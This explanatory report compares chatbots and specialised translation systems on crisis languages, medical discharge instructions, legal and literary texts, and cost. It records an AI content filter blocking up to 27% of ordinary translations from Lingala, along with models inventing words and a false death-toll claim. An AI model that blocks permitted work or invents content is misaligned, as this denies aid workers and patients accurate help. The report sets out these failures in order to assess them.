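In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on 2,100 sentences, mostly about COVID-19, from medical articles, Wikipedia, news, public announcements and medical conversations. Of the 36 languages, 19 were priorities for aid organisations, among them Dinka, Hausa and Pashto. The tests, run in 2026, covered Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several general models, translating to and from English.

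The table gives chrF++ scores, a version of chrF that also counts shared words. The first figure in each cell is for translation from English and the second for translation into English.

| Language | Google | Microsoft | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.1 / 64.1 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 63.1 / 64.0 | 65.7 / 64.0 |
| Swahili | 61.6 / 68.1 | 60.0 / 64.0 | 60.2 / 67.9 | 60.6 / 68.1 |
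| Burmese | 54.6 / 61.8 | 48.2 / 57.0 | 52.6 / 60.9 | 54.5 / 61.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 47.9 / 52.9 | 45.9 / 48.4 | 47.5 / 52.5 | 49.1 / 50.9 |
| Pashto | 48.5 / 65.9 | 39.5 / 58.8 | 40.1 / 64.7 | 41.5 / 65.0 |
| Lingala | 43.9 / 47.9 | 65.6 / 52.2 | 45.7 / 48.9 | 46.1 / 39.1 |
| Tigrinya (Ethiopia) | 25.4 / 53.7 | 24.1 / 51.2 | 24.3 / 56.2 | 24.0 / 56.8 |
| Dinka | 25.3 / 33.6 | – | – / 30.7 | 20.8 / 18.7 |

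Google scored highest for most languages in both directions. From English into nine widely used languages, Google and GPT-5.4 were almost level, with averages of 64.1 and 63.6. In the 17 priority languages with scores for both, Google averaged 41.7 and GPT-5.4 averaged 38.8, and Google was ahead in 14.

The exceptions are Burmese and Kinyarwanda. Bansal and colleagues name GPT-5.4 as the best system for translating into both, but it led on only one of their two main measures in each. In Burmese it led on BLEU and tied with Google on chrF++, a score based mainly on shared characters. In Kinyarwanda it led on chrF++, but Microsoft had the higher BLEU score.

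Microsoft's score into Lingala is almost 20 points above anyone else's, and well above its own score from Lingala, the easier direction. This may be because its training data included the test sentences, which have been public since 2020. Bansal and colleagues suspect contamination elsewhere in the test. Into Spanish, the systems scored 51 to 59 BLEU on sentences from Wikipedia and medical articles, but only 33 to 45 on conversations from a source that is not public.

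Some of GPT-5.4's low scores for translation into English come from OpenAI's content filter, which blocked 27% of translations from Lingala, 18% from Luganda and 17% from Sorani Kurdish. The researchers scored each blocked translation as blank. Leaving out the blocked sentences raised the model's Luganda score from 48.0 to 56.8, slightly above Google's 55.2 on the full set. The lower figure is more relevant to an aid worker in an emergency, who can't use a blocked translation, but it understates how well the model can translate Luganda.

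Other failures came from the models themselves. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani, which uses a different script. Gemini mistranslated a Nigerian Fulfulde sentence about ways to measure mortality as a claim that people were using tricks to inflate the death toll.

Bansal and colleagues counted a system as usable if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++. Of the 19 priority languages, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translation from English, so where Google outscored the chatbots, it often still fell short of these thresholds.

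### Specialised models for small languages

Meta's successor to NLLB covers more than 1,600 languages, far more than NLLB did. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes its systems, which are all built on the general model Llama 3. OMT-LLaMA is a translation-tuned model with up to 8 billion parameters. OMT-NLLB is a 3-billion-parameter encoder-decoder model that translates from almost any language but into only about 250. The developers combined public text collections with artificial translations and new human translations into 108 very small languages.

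The table shows chrF++ scores for translation from English, with the languages grouped by how much parallel text exists for them.

| System | Kind | High | Middle | Low | Very low | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMT-LLaMA, 8 billion parameters | tuned | 60.7 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| NLLB-200, 3 billion | classic | 62.9 | 46.8 | 24.6 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion | general | 63.6 | 43.7 | 26.0 | 16.0 | 13.4 |
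| Gemma 3, 27 billion | general | 62.6 | 40.9 | 24.0 | 14.8 | 11.6 |
| TranslateGemma, 27 billion | tuned | 59.5 | 42.0 | 22.1 | 15.5 | 12.4 |
| Tower+, 72 billion | tuned | 58.9 | 26.9 | 15.2 | 11.3 | 10.3 |

OMT-LLaMA's advantage is largest in the "low" group, where it leads a general model 15 times its size by almost five points. In the last two groups, every system's translations overlap very little with the reference translations. Tower+ is the largest specialised model in the table but scores worst in every group, because its developers tuned it for a few dozen languages. Specialising a model in translation therefore helps only if its training covered the language being translated.

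Alastruey and colleagues conclude that specialising models may be a more reliable route to multilingual translation than making them larger, because their models of 1 to 8 billion parameters match or beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. But Llama 3 dates from 2024, and they compared their models only with ones that anyone can download, not with Google Translate, Claude or Gemini.

Alastruey and colleagues used the Bible to test as many languages as possible, since it exists in 1,560 of them. They estimated that OMT-LLaMA conveys the core meaning of most sentences when translating into English from 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB. When translating from English, the other systems scored close to chance on all but 300 to 400 languages, and the new models on all but about 1,200. Alastruey and colleagues note that there is no automatic way to check whether translations into languages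 with little written data are grammatical.

*Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (de Gibert and de Gibert, 2026) shows more directly what happens when tuning leaves a language out. It compares small downloadable models translating between Esperanto and English, Spanish and Catalan, in both directions. NLLB models came first in all six directions. The researchers conclude that general models outperform translation-tuned ones, but their scores support this only for translation into Esperanto, where the general model Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) beat the translation-tuned Tower+ (9 billion) by 4 to 8 points. Tower+ was slightly ahead, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, when translating out of Esperanto.

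Esperanto is unusual among low-resource languages because its Wikipedia has more than 380,000 articles. A general model has probably been trained on a lot of Esperanto text, and tuning on other languages seems to have weakened Tower+'s ability to write it. In a small blind test of translation between Spanish and Esperanto, one annotator for each direction ranked three systems, and they chose NLLB as best about half the time. A version of Llama tuned on Esperanto was the most likely to invent or leave out information.

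### Why Tencent's ranking points the other way

In *Hy-MT3*'s November 2026 ranking, the leading general models in thinking mode scored 93 to 97 on translation between 64 "lower-resource" languages and Chinese or English. Microsoft Translator scored 76 with Chinese and 79 with English. Under the OpenAI judge, the general models scored 88 to 91 and Microsoft 77 to 78, a smaller but still large gap. These results conflict with the crisis study, partly because the two tests differ in several ways.

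The most important difference is in the languages tested. Tencent tested the 64 languages it had newly added to its own model, including Swedish, Danish, Greek and Finnish, which have plenty of text online. Only six of the crisis study's 19 priority languages are among them: Amharic, Somali, Nepali, Pashto and the two kinds of Kurdish. Tencent also dropped Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi from its WMT 2026 score. It did not test Google Translate, which led in the crisis study.

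The crisis study used cheaper or older general models. It tested the budget models Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and ran GPT-5.4 with reasoning off to save time and money. In Tencent's low-resource test, reasoning raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 85.8 to 90.5 for translation between English and the 64 languages.

Newer models have improved quickly in some languages with little written data. *M-GATE* uses AI judges to score translations from 0 to 1. In Fijian, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.38 and Claude Fable 5, a later model, scored 0.62. In Guarani, the scores were 0.47 and 0.70. The gain in Kinyarwanda was much smaller, from 0.61 to 0.65.

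Tencent also averages the scores for both directions, which can hide weaker translation into the language with less written data. In the crisis study, Gemini scored about the same as Google from Amharic into English (61.1 against 61.0) but lower from English into Amharic (32.6 against 35.8).

Finally, the two tests measure quality differently, and this alone can reverse a ranking. Bansal and colleagues also report COMET scores for the nine priority languages that the metric supports. For translation into English, Google beat Gemini in seven of the nine on chrF++, an overlap score, but Gemini beat Google in eight of the nine when COMET scored the same translations. Most of the differences are small, and COMET is known to be weak on small languages and medical text, so the researchers did not rely on it. Still, the crisis study's overlap scores may favour Google, and Tencent's AI judges may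 favour general models.

The two results may therefore both be right. The best general models of late 2026 probably lead in languages such as Finnish, and perhaps Nepali. Google Translate could still be ahead in Dinka or Kanuri, where neither study tested the newest general models.

### Why the scores are least reliable here

Learned metrics are trained on human ratings, which seldom cover small languages. Carraro and colleagues do not use COMET or MetricX as main evidence for Nheengatu because nobody has checked them in that language. But in Esperanto, MetricX and COMET agreed with the annotators better than overlap metrics did, even without training on Esperanto ratings. Esperanto draws most of its vocabulary from Romance languages, which may have helped.

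A metric may fail to detect that a translation is in the wrong language. Alastruey and colleagues found this often enough that they used a separate program to identify each output's language and corrected the scores accordingly. AI judges depend on the same scarce text as the translation systems they assess, which may be why one ranked GPT-OSS first in Ladin at WMT 2026.

Reference translations are also a problem because many small languages have no agreed spelling. Carraro and colleagues found at least four spelling traditions in written Nheengatu. Word forms with more than one spelling make up 70.3% of the running Nheengatu text in their training data, compared with 31.8% of the Portuguese. The official Nheengatu translation of Brazil's constitution spells one plural two ways, 63 times without an accent and 23 times with one. A correct translation loses points on any overlap metric if its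 spelling differs from the reference.

Overlap scores can also miss bad output. When Carraro and colleagues forced their model to use prescribed legal terms, repetitive, runaway text became three to five times as common, but chrF++ hardly changed. Testing only on written text can hide improvements too. Adding transcribed conversations to the training data raised their scores on speech by 24 to 27 points but left those on written text unchanged.

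The remedy is to ask people who speak the language, but few studies do this. Researchers at IBM in Brazil built earlier Nheengatu translators and asked speakers how useful they were. According to Carraro and colleagues, the speakers' judgments differed substantially from the automatic scores. The paper does not include a comparison in which Nheengatu speakers rank chatbots and specialised systems.

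Alastruey and colleagues had human raters compare OMT-LLaMA, in 57 translation directions, with the rival that had the best automatic scores. OMT-LLaMA was ahead in 44, with an average of 3.38 out of 5 against 2.67. Its lead was largest in translation from larger languages into smaller ones, at 2.99 against 1.61. Raters mostly gave both systems the lowest possible score in three directions, including Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico.

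Bansal and colleagues could not find speakers of these languages within their budget, so four people compared English translations with an English reference and rated them from 1 to 5. For Eritrean Tigrinya, Gemini averaged 3.7 and Microsoft 3.1. For Lingala, both averaged about 3.6, although Microsoft had higher overlap scores. For Dinka, Gemini averaged 1.8, and each rater found critical errors in 38% to 60% of the sentences. These ratings cover only translation into English, the easier direction.

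### Translating from a grammar book

For many languages, the best available source is a linguist's description. About 1,900 languages have a grammar of at least 300 pages, according to *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025). General models can take such a book as part of the prompt without further training, but classic translation models cannot.

In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could translate Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with almost no presence on the web, using reference materials in the prompt. *SIEVE* (2026) describes one version of the prompt as containing about 50,000 tokens of grammar and word lists, along with about 375 sentences paired with English translations. The first system scored 45.8 on chrF when translating from English into Kalamang. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole grammar book at once,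 later scored 59.1, above the human score on the same test.

Later experiments suggest that a grammar book helps a model mostly as a small collection of parallel text, although the earlier results looked like evidence that a model can learn a language from its rules. According to *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), researchers found in 2025 that the gains came only from the books' example sentences, and that models could not use the explanations of grammar effectively. Others found that models struggle with complex rules and that picking the right rule for a sentence is a bottleneck.

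*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on pairs of artificial languages, with a formal grammar for each pair in the prompt. The models could not have seen these languages in training, so they had to apply the rules. Accuracy fell markedly as the grammars and the sentences got longer. Their most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the vocabulary, making up new words and leaving source words untranslated.

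*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach a model to make better use of several kinds of reference material in its prompt. For now, example translations are the more dependable aid. Alastruey and colleagues tested OMT-LLaMA on 20 of its hardest languages, giving it example translations that resembled each text. Its chrF++ score rose from 29.9 to 36.2 into English, but only from 24.1 to 26.8 out of English. Further training on parallel text helped more with translation out of English, raising that score to 28.9.

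According to Carraro and colleagues, training NLLB further is still the strongest approach to translation into the Indigenous languages of the Americas. In the 2025 AmericasNLP competition for these languages, only one team beat an NLLB baseline trained this way, and it did so in one language, by 0.82 chrF++ points. Carraro and colleagues built their own Nheengatu system from NLLB and about 13,000 sentence pairs. It scored around 32 on new articles of the constitution and 45 to 47 on speech. Having a language model correct its translations did not improve the results.

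## Evidence from use by professionals and companies

Hospitals, law firms and publishers need to know whether a translation of their own documents is safe to use. Hospital researchers have studied this most closely, and some count the errors that could harm a patient. There is much less evidence on legal texts, and the evidence on literature is mostly translators' opinions. Translation companies' choice of system is indirect evidence, because it also depends on price and convenience.

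### Hospital discharge instructions

When patients go home, the hospital gives them written instructions about medicines, warning signs and follow-up visits. Doctors in the United States usually write these in English, and professional translation often takes days. A federal rule requires a qualified person to review machine translations when accuracy is essential.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of errors. The researchers compared professional translations of 34 discharge instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital with translations by Azure AI Translator, a classic engine from Microsoft. Other professional translators scored 148 sections without knowing who or what had translated them. The researchers called an error clinically impactful if it could delay or impair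 care, or harm the patient. In one example, "nasogastric tube" became "test tube".

| Language | Sections with such an error, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The machine did as well as the professionals on Spanish sections and much worse in the other languages. The professionals' error rates were also high, perhaps because the scorers were strict. A single scorer judged each section, and the threshold included errors that would only delay care. A study that reports only the machine's error rate can therefore make the machine look more dangerous, relative to current practice, than it is.

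*Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored within 1.6 points of professional translators on a 100-point quality scale. Reviewers preferred GPT-4o's translation 52% of the time.

*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions in six languages: a professional translation, GPT-4o's translation, and GPT-4o's translation corrected by a professional. In Armenian, GPT-4o averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, the professionals 3.6 and the corrected version 3.9. GPT-4o was about level with the professionals in Bengali and Spanish, and weakest in Armenian and Somali. Across all six languages, the evaluators preferred the corrected version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%.

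*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Google Translate and professional translators on the same texts, in Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese. Both systems passed the researchers' test on most measures, and the rate of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly among the three. The reviewers often mistook machine translations for professional ones. These results do not show whether a chatbot is better than a specialised translation system.

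Other studies found differences between the systems in languages that they translate less well. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the review *Beyond translation* reports accuracy of about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of the instruction sets. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT-4 scored higher than Google Translate in Albanian, by 3.75 to 3.19 out of 5, but found no significant difference in Portuguese or Vietnamese.

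Both kinds of system can fail in languages with little written data. Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, asked the hospital's translators to put machine translations back into English without seeing the original. ChatGPT and Google Translate both produced nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali.

DeepL rarely appears in this research. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included it in a pilot study that used overlap metrics to score translations of two invented medical summaries. For the harder summary in Arabic, Google Translate scored 67.9 BLEU, DeepL 66.9 and GPT-4o 63.0. However, the agency that supplied the Arabic reference had drafted it with AI translation tools, which may have skewed these scores. In Chinese, where people had translated the reference from scratch, GPT-4o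 scored 26.6 on the same summary and the other two scored 26.0.

#### Newer models, scored only by software

Most of these studies tested models that their makers have since replaced. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each model translated 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and then back into English. A program called LaBSE scored how similar the result was in meaning to the original, up to a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.952 for Tagalog and Haitian Creole and 0.948 for the four languages with the most data. From this, the researchers concluded that the models preserve medical meaning in both groups.

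That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Translating back into English can hide errors, because a strong model may produce the intended meaning even from a clumsy Creole sentence. The researchers got nearly the same scores when a different model did the back-translation, but that model may hide the same errors. Jue's translators, who speak the languages, noticed the invented words. A similarity score for a whole passage may also barely change when one dose is wrong. In a direct comparison with professional translations, the languages with little data scored 0.837 on the learned metric COMET, and those with the most scored 0.879.

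#### What a small sample can show

| Study | Systems | Languages | Texts | Reviewers | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Spanish | 20 | 3 medical translators | fewer mistranslations than professionals |
| Brewster and colleagues | GPT-4o, version of November 2024 | Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali, Spanish | 20 | 42 translators, clinicians and family caregivers | average risk scores only |
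| *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* | GPT-4o, Google Translate | Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese | 53 | professional medical interpreters | no significant difference from professionals |
| Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate, September 2024 | Albanian, Portuguese, Vietnamese | 4 | 1 translator per language | none for ChatGPT-4, five for the other tools |
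| Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spanish | 100 | 2 doctors, 2 interpreters | none after review |

Finding no harmful errors in a small sample is weak evidence that they are rare. ChatGPT-4 made none in 12 translations, four texts in each of three languages. If 22% of its translations contained a harmful error, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Finding none in the 100 Spanish texts is much stronger evidence, since it makes a rate above about 3% unlikely. But at a 3% rate, a hospital that issues 10,000 Spanish instructions a year could still issue 300 with harmful errors.

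A small sample can also hide a real difference. In Seattle, eight of the 34 machine-translated Spanish instructions contained a clinically impactful error, compared with four of the professional translations. The difference was not statistically significant, but 34 instructions are too few to show that the two rates are equal.

Some studies test whether machine translation is non-inferior to professional translation. Researchers decide in advance how much worse the machine may score, and it passes if the largest shortfall in the estimated range is within that margin. The result therefore depends on the margin. Martos and colleagues allowed less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, while the emergency department study allowed 0.5. In Seattle, the machine's Spanish scored 0.08 points below the professionals' on preserving meaning, with an estimated range from 0.04 better to 0.20 worse. It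 narrowly failed at the 0.2 margin but would have passed at 0.5.

Results on one kind of document may not carry over to others. In the Seattle sample, 27 of the 34 instructions came from templates, so they were probably more regular than a doctor's letter about an unusual case.

### Legal texts

Nobody has published a comparable count of legally serious errors for chatbots and specialised systems. *Evaluation of LLM for English to Hindi Legal Domain Machine Translation Systems* (Singh, Kumar and Ekbal, 2025) describes the largest recent test, a suite of 5,000 English sentences from legal documents that the researchers added to the 2025 WMT competition. They scored 37 systems automatically. Two experts in English and Hindi then used a scale of 1 to 100 to rate the accuracy and fluency of the 20 systems with the highest BLEU scores.

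| System | Kind | BLEU | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general | 33.4 | 84.7 |
| Claude 4 | general | 31.1 | 82.0 |
| ONLINE-B | commercial engine | 31.8 | 81.7 |
| Tower+ 9B | tuned | 25.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | general | 26.0 | 80.7 |
| NLLB | classic | 27.9 | 78.7 |
| Tower+ 72B | tuned | 23.5 | 76.7 |

The general model Claude 4 came first, with the commercial engine ONLINE-B and a small tuned model close behind. The experts' scores are too imprecise to separate them. Three other entries, all under names that Tencent's systems used that year, had identical results on all six automatic metrics, so they almost certainly submitted the same translations. The experts gave them 78.7, 78.3 and 77.7. Scores for the same text can therefore differ by a point, which is more than the gap between Claude 4 and ONLINE-B.

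The experts may also have rated only a few samples or given overall impressions. Of the 20 averages, 19 are whole numbers or end in a third or two thirds, which would be very unlikely if each were the average of hundreds of separate sentence scores.

An average of accuracy and fluency would also hide the errors lawyers worry about. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) repeats examples that translators gave the BBC. Ariella Baltié, a legal translator, found two serious errors near the start of one AI translation from French. It rendered "le demandeur", the claimant in a lawsuit, as "the requester", and it turned a phrase identifying a woman as the wife of Y into a statement that she was marrying Y. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, has seen the symbol for "micro" rendered as "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high. These examples don't establish how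 often such errors occur or which systems make them.

### Literature and scholarly texts

Literary translators have mostly reported their own experience. Illényi (2026) interviewed Hungarian translators for *„Na, rájössz-e, hogy milyen hülyeséget válaszoltam?”* in the magazine HVG. Many use DeepL or ChatGPT as an aid but do not translate whole books with them, which publishers forbid. Ágnes Tótfalusi, who has translated Stendhal and Michel Houellebecq, avoids both kinds of tool because they do not speed up easy passages and they muddle hard ones. An editor described a manuscript that still contained an invitation to subscribe to ChatGPT's premium version, so at least one translator had used it without checking the result.

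These interviews are stronger evidence of translators' working habits than of translation quality. Translators have a financial interest in how the tools are judged, and those who avoid the tools may not know what current versions can do. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, general models ranked above Google Translate on sentences from novels. That is better evidence of quality, although an AI judge did the scoring. Neither source covers a whole novel, where a translator has to keep a character's voice consistent over hundreds of pages.

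At least one expert evaluation covers scholarly prose. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), three commercial language models translated the ancient Greek physician Galen, and specialists marked the errors under a modified version of MQM. All three models produced catastrophic failures on passages in which more than 30% of the terms were rare. The researchers suggest counting rare words first to find the passages an expert should check.

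### What companies run, and what a switch proves

Translation companies now combine general models and specialised systems. Google sells both an older-style translation model and one based on Gemini. DeepL says on its website that its translator is available inside Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets chatbots call outside programs. Someone who asks Claude for a translation with this connection switched on may therefore get a translation produced by DeepL.

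Some companies are turning to specialised translation systems and others to general-purpose models. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, uses DeepL for more than a third of its volume, according to the announcement *Harvey taps DeepL to power legal-grade AI translation for global law firms* (2026), dated August 19. Two weeks later, the translation company Smartling (2026) announced that it had become an OpenAI partner, used OpenAI's technology and offered its services inside ChatGPT. These choices don't show which kind of system translates better, since they point to opposite conclusions.

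Each company may well have chosen sensibly for its own customers. In its announcement, Harvey stresses security, which a law firm might value more than a slightly better translation. A company that already pays for ChatGPT avoids another contract and some training if staff use it to translate, and advertising a well-known AI partner helps sales. Popularity is also weak evidence of translation quality. According to Colliander, Google said in spring 2026 that Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month for more than a billion users, but the service is free and already on many phones.

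The effect on translators' work shows that customers are switching to AI. In a survey by the Swedish union DIK, which Colliander also cites, 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to get work, and 46% said it was pushing pay down. These figures do not show that AI translates as well as they do, because a customer might accept a slightly worse translation for a much lower price.

### Tests that organisations run themselves

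Companies often run their own tests to justify choosing a system or to advertise one. For example, the translation company DATAmundi reported in August 2026 that its AIDA Agents had improved general and terminology-constrained translation (Stasimioti, 2026, *DATAmundi Tests AIDA Agents on General and Terminology-Constrained Translation*). Readers of such reports should check who chose the texts, who scored them and which competing systems the test included.

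Google's human evaluation of TranslateGemma is strong in its use of WMT texts and professional translators. But the published results compare TranslateGemma only with untuned versions of Google's own model, so they cannot show whether it is better than DeepL or GPT.

The Seattle hospital's choice of system shows that buyers may do little testing. Before the main study, its language staff compared a classic engine, Azure AI Translator, with a general model from OpenAI, also supplied by Microsoft, on two discharge instructions in each of four languages. The staff preferred Azure AI Translator, and the managers responsible for the software strongly preferred it because they feared that a language model would invent content.

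The hospital then tried to improve the engine by training it on the hospital's approved translations: 1,917 documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Microsoft did not offer this option for Somali. Bilingual staff compared the engine's output before and after training, again on two instructions per language and without knowing which was which. Only the Vietnamese had improved, so the hospital used the trained version only for Vietnamese.

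Eight instructions are too few to show how often either system invents or drops content, so the managers based their decision on caution. The larger test then found clinically impactful errors in 92% of the engine's Somali sections. That test did not include the general model, so its results don't show whether that model would have done better. GPT-4o's low Somali ratings in the study by Brewster and colleagues suggest that the general model would also have struggled.

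The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit that has translated more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles with AI, measured how much its translators had to correct. Its founder, John Zimmerman, published the results in April 2026. According to Colliander, the study covered 119 articles in ten language pairs and 1,068 hours of work, about nine hours per article. The translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication. Three quarters of their corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and 5% to 6% of the errors changed the meaning.

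OKA chose the articles and its own translators corrected them, so no one independent checked for errors they missed. This matters because Wikipedia's editors restricted several of OKA's paid translators in spring 2026 after finding invented content, including wrong source references. Zimmerman replied that editors had flagged far fewer than 1% of the articles. The study did not test a rival system, but its result is more credible because it goes against OKA's interest in cheap translation. Zimmerman concluded that the texts need human review before publication.

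### Price and speed

For customers who publish machine translations without review, price may matter more than a small difference in quality. Classic translation services usually charge per character, while providers of general models charge per token (a word or piece of a word) for both the text sent and the text produced, including any reasoning. A company can also rent a processor by the hour and run a downloadable model on it.

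A million English words are about six million characters, including spaces. The calculation below assumes two million tokens of source text and instructions, two million tokens of translation and, in thinking mode, ten tokens of reasoning for each token of translation. List prices change and differ between suppliers, so the prices used here are invented round numbers that readers can replace with current ones.

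| Option | Quantity | Invented price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic online engine | 6 million characters | $20 per million characters | $120 |
| Tuned model with 12 billion parameters, on a rented processor | 2.3 hours | $3 per hour | $7 |
| General model, thinking off | 2 million tokens in, 2 million out | $2 in and $12 out, per million | $28 |
| General model, thinking on | 2 million tokens in, 22 million out | the same | $268 |

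The thinking setting changes the general model's price almost tenfold, from well below the classic engine's price to more than double it. The tuned model's $7 excludes the cost of the engineer who sets it up and of the processor's idle hours, which would make up most of the cost for a small customer.

The time for the tuned model, TranslateGemma, is estimated from measurements of Gemma 3, a general model with 12 billion parameters. TranslateGemma comes in the same size and has the same design, so it should run at about the same speed. An uncompressed copy of Gemma 3 averaged 735 characters a second on one Nvidia H100, a processor common in data centres. At that rate, six million characters take 2.3 hours.

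By Google's figures, its older-style engine takes 100 milliseconds per request. At that speed, translating a million words, sent one 20-word sentence at a time, would take about 83 minutes. A model 20 times slower would need about 28 hours. Customers can send many requests at once, so the difference matters little for a manual due next week, but it matters a lot in a live chat, where each reply would take two seconds instead of 0.1 seconds.

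Once a person checks the translation, these costs hardly matter. In the study by Brewster and colleagues, translators took 16.8 minutes to translate a text averaging 75 words and 7.1 minutes to correct GPT-4o's version. At that pace, correcting a million words would take about 1,590 hours and, at a hypothetical $30 an hour, cost about $47,600. The thinking model costs $148 more than the classic engine, so it would pay for itself if it shortened the correction work by half a percent. The time saved by correcting instead of translating depends heavily on the language. In Armenian, where GPT-4o did badly, correcting took 11.2 minutes and translating from scratch took 13.0, a difference that was not significant.

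A free service that translates a trillion words a month handles about 2.3 million characters a second. Spread perfectly evenly, that load would occupy about 3,100 processors, each translating at the speed of the uncompressed Gemma 3, or about ten times as many if every request used ten times the computing. Google uses its own chips and models, so these figures are not estimates of its costs, but they show why a provider might keep a small, fast model for ordinary requests even if a larger one translated better.

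#### How much quality survives in small models

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by compressing it. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a separate WMT competition for this. Most teams had to compress the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, while others could start from any model with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The organisers ran every entry on the same kind of processor.

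The main method was quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Gemma 3 normally uses 16 bits per parameter, so 12 billion parameters take up about 24 GB. At 4 bits they take up about 6 GB. Some teams instead removed parts of the network or replaced its large tables of parameters with smaller approximations. The table shows scores for Czech into German. Higher CometKiwi scores and lower MetricX scores are better.

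| Model | Size (GiB) | Characters per second | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, uncompressed | 22.7 | 735 | 56.3 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3, 8 bits | 10.7 | 5,591 | 56.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 bits | 6.0 | 4,890 | 54.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 bits, half of one component removed | 4.3 | 5,475 | 44.3 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 3, 4 bits, tables approximated | 5.0 | 877 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B, 4 bits | 9.6 | 1,070 | 58.7 | 6.1 |
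| Tilde's Czech–German model, 15 billion parameters, 4 bits | 9.4 | 1,407 | 59.3 | 6.2 |
| Tilde's smaller version, 8 billion parameters, 4 bits | 5.3 | 2,228 | 58.0 | 6.4 |

Quantisation barely reduced measured quality, even when it shrank the model to a quarter of its original size. Removing or approximating parts of the network severely reduced quality, and further training did not restore it. The 8-bit version was more than seven times as fast as the original, so it would translate a million words in about 18 minutes. Much of that gain comes from the software that runs the model. With a slower program, another 8-bit version of Gemma 3 ran at only 393 characters a second, about half the speed of the uncompressed model.

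The last three rows compare a general model with specialised ones of similar or smaller size. Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, trained its models for Czech and German. Its larger model and the general Gemma 4 take up almost the same space, and each is slightly ahead on one of the two metrics. Tilde's smaller model is just over half the size of Gemma 4 and loses less than a point on CometKiwi. For a single pair of languages, specialisation therefore seems to save memory more than it raises quality. Gemma 4 can also translate into Chinese and Arabic, where it scored well above Gemma 3.

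These scores come only from metrics that work without a reference translation, and in 2025 such metrics were poor at picking out the best translations. They can also go badly wrong. One compressed version of Gemma 3 scored 70.7 on CometKiwi for Egyptian Arabic, nine points above the uncompressed model, but scored lower than that model in the other two directions. Gowda and colleagues warn that systems can exploit these metrics, and they plan to add scores based on references and AI judges. Nobody has yet checked whether compression makes rare but serious errors, such as a wrong dose, more common.

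## How to check a claim about the latest models

Someone who reads that the newest chatbot translates as well as DeepL will rarely find a published test of those two versions, because companies have usually released new models by the time researchers have scored the previous ones. A reader can still check exactly what is claimed and how it was tested, and a company can run its own test.

### Making the claim testable

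The claim "chatbots now match translation software" is too vague to refute, because it would always be true of some chatbot, some software and some meaning of "match". Adding eight details makes it testable. In an invented example, the company with the infusion-pump manual wants to know whether it can switch to a chatbot for Polish.

| Detail | The company's version |
|---|---|
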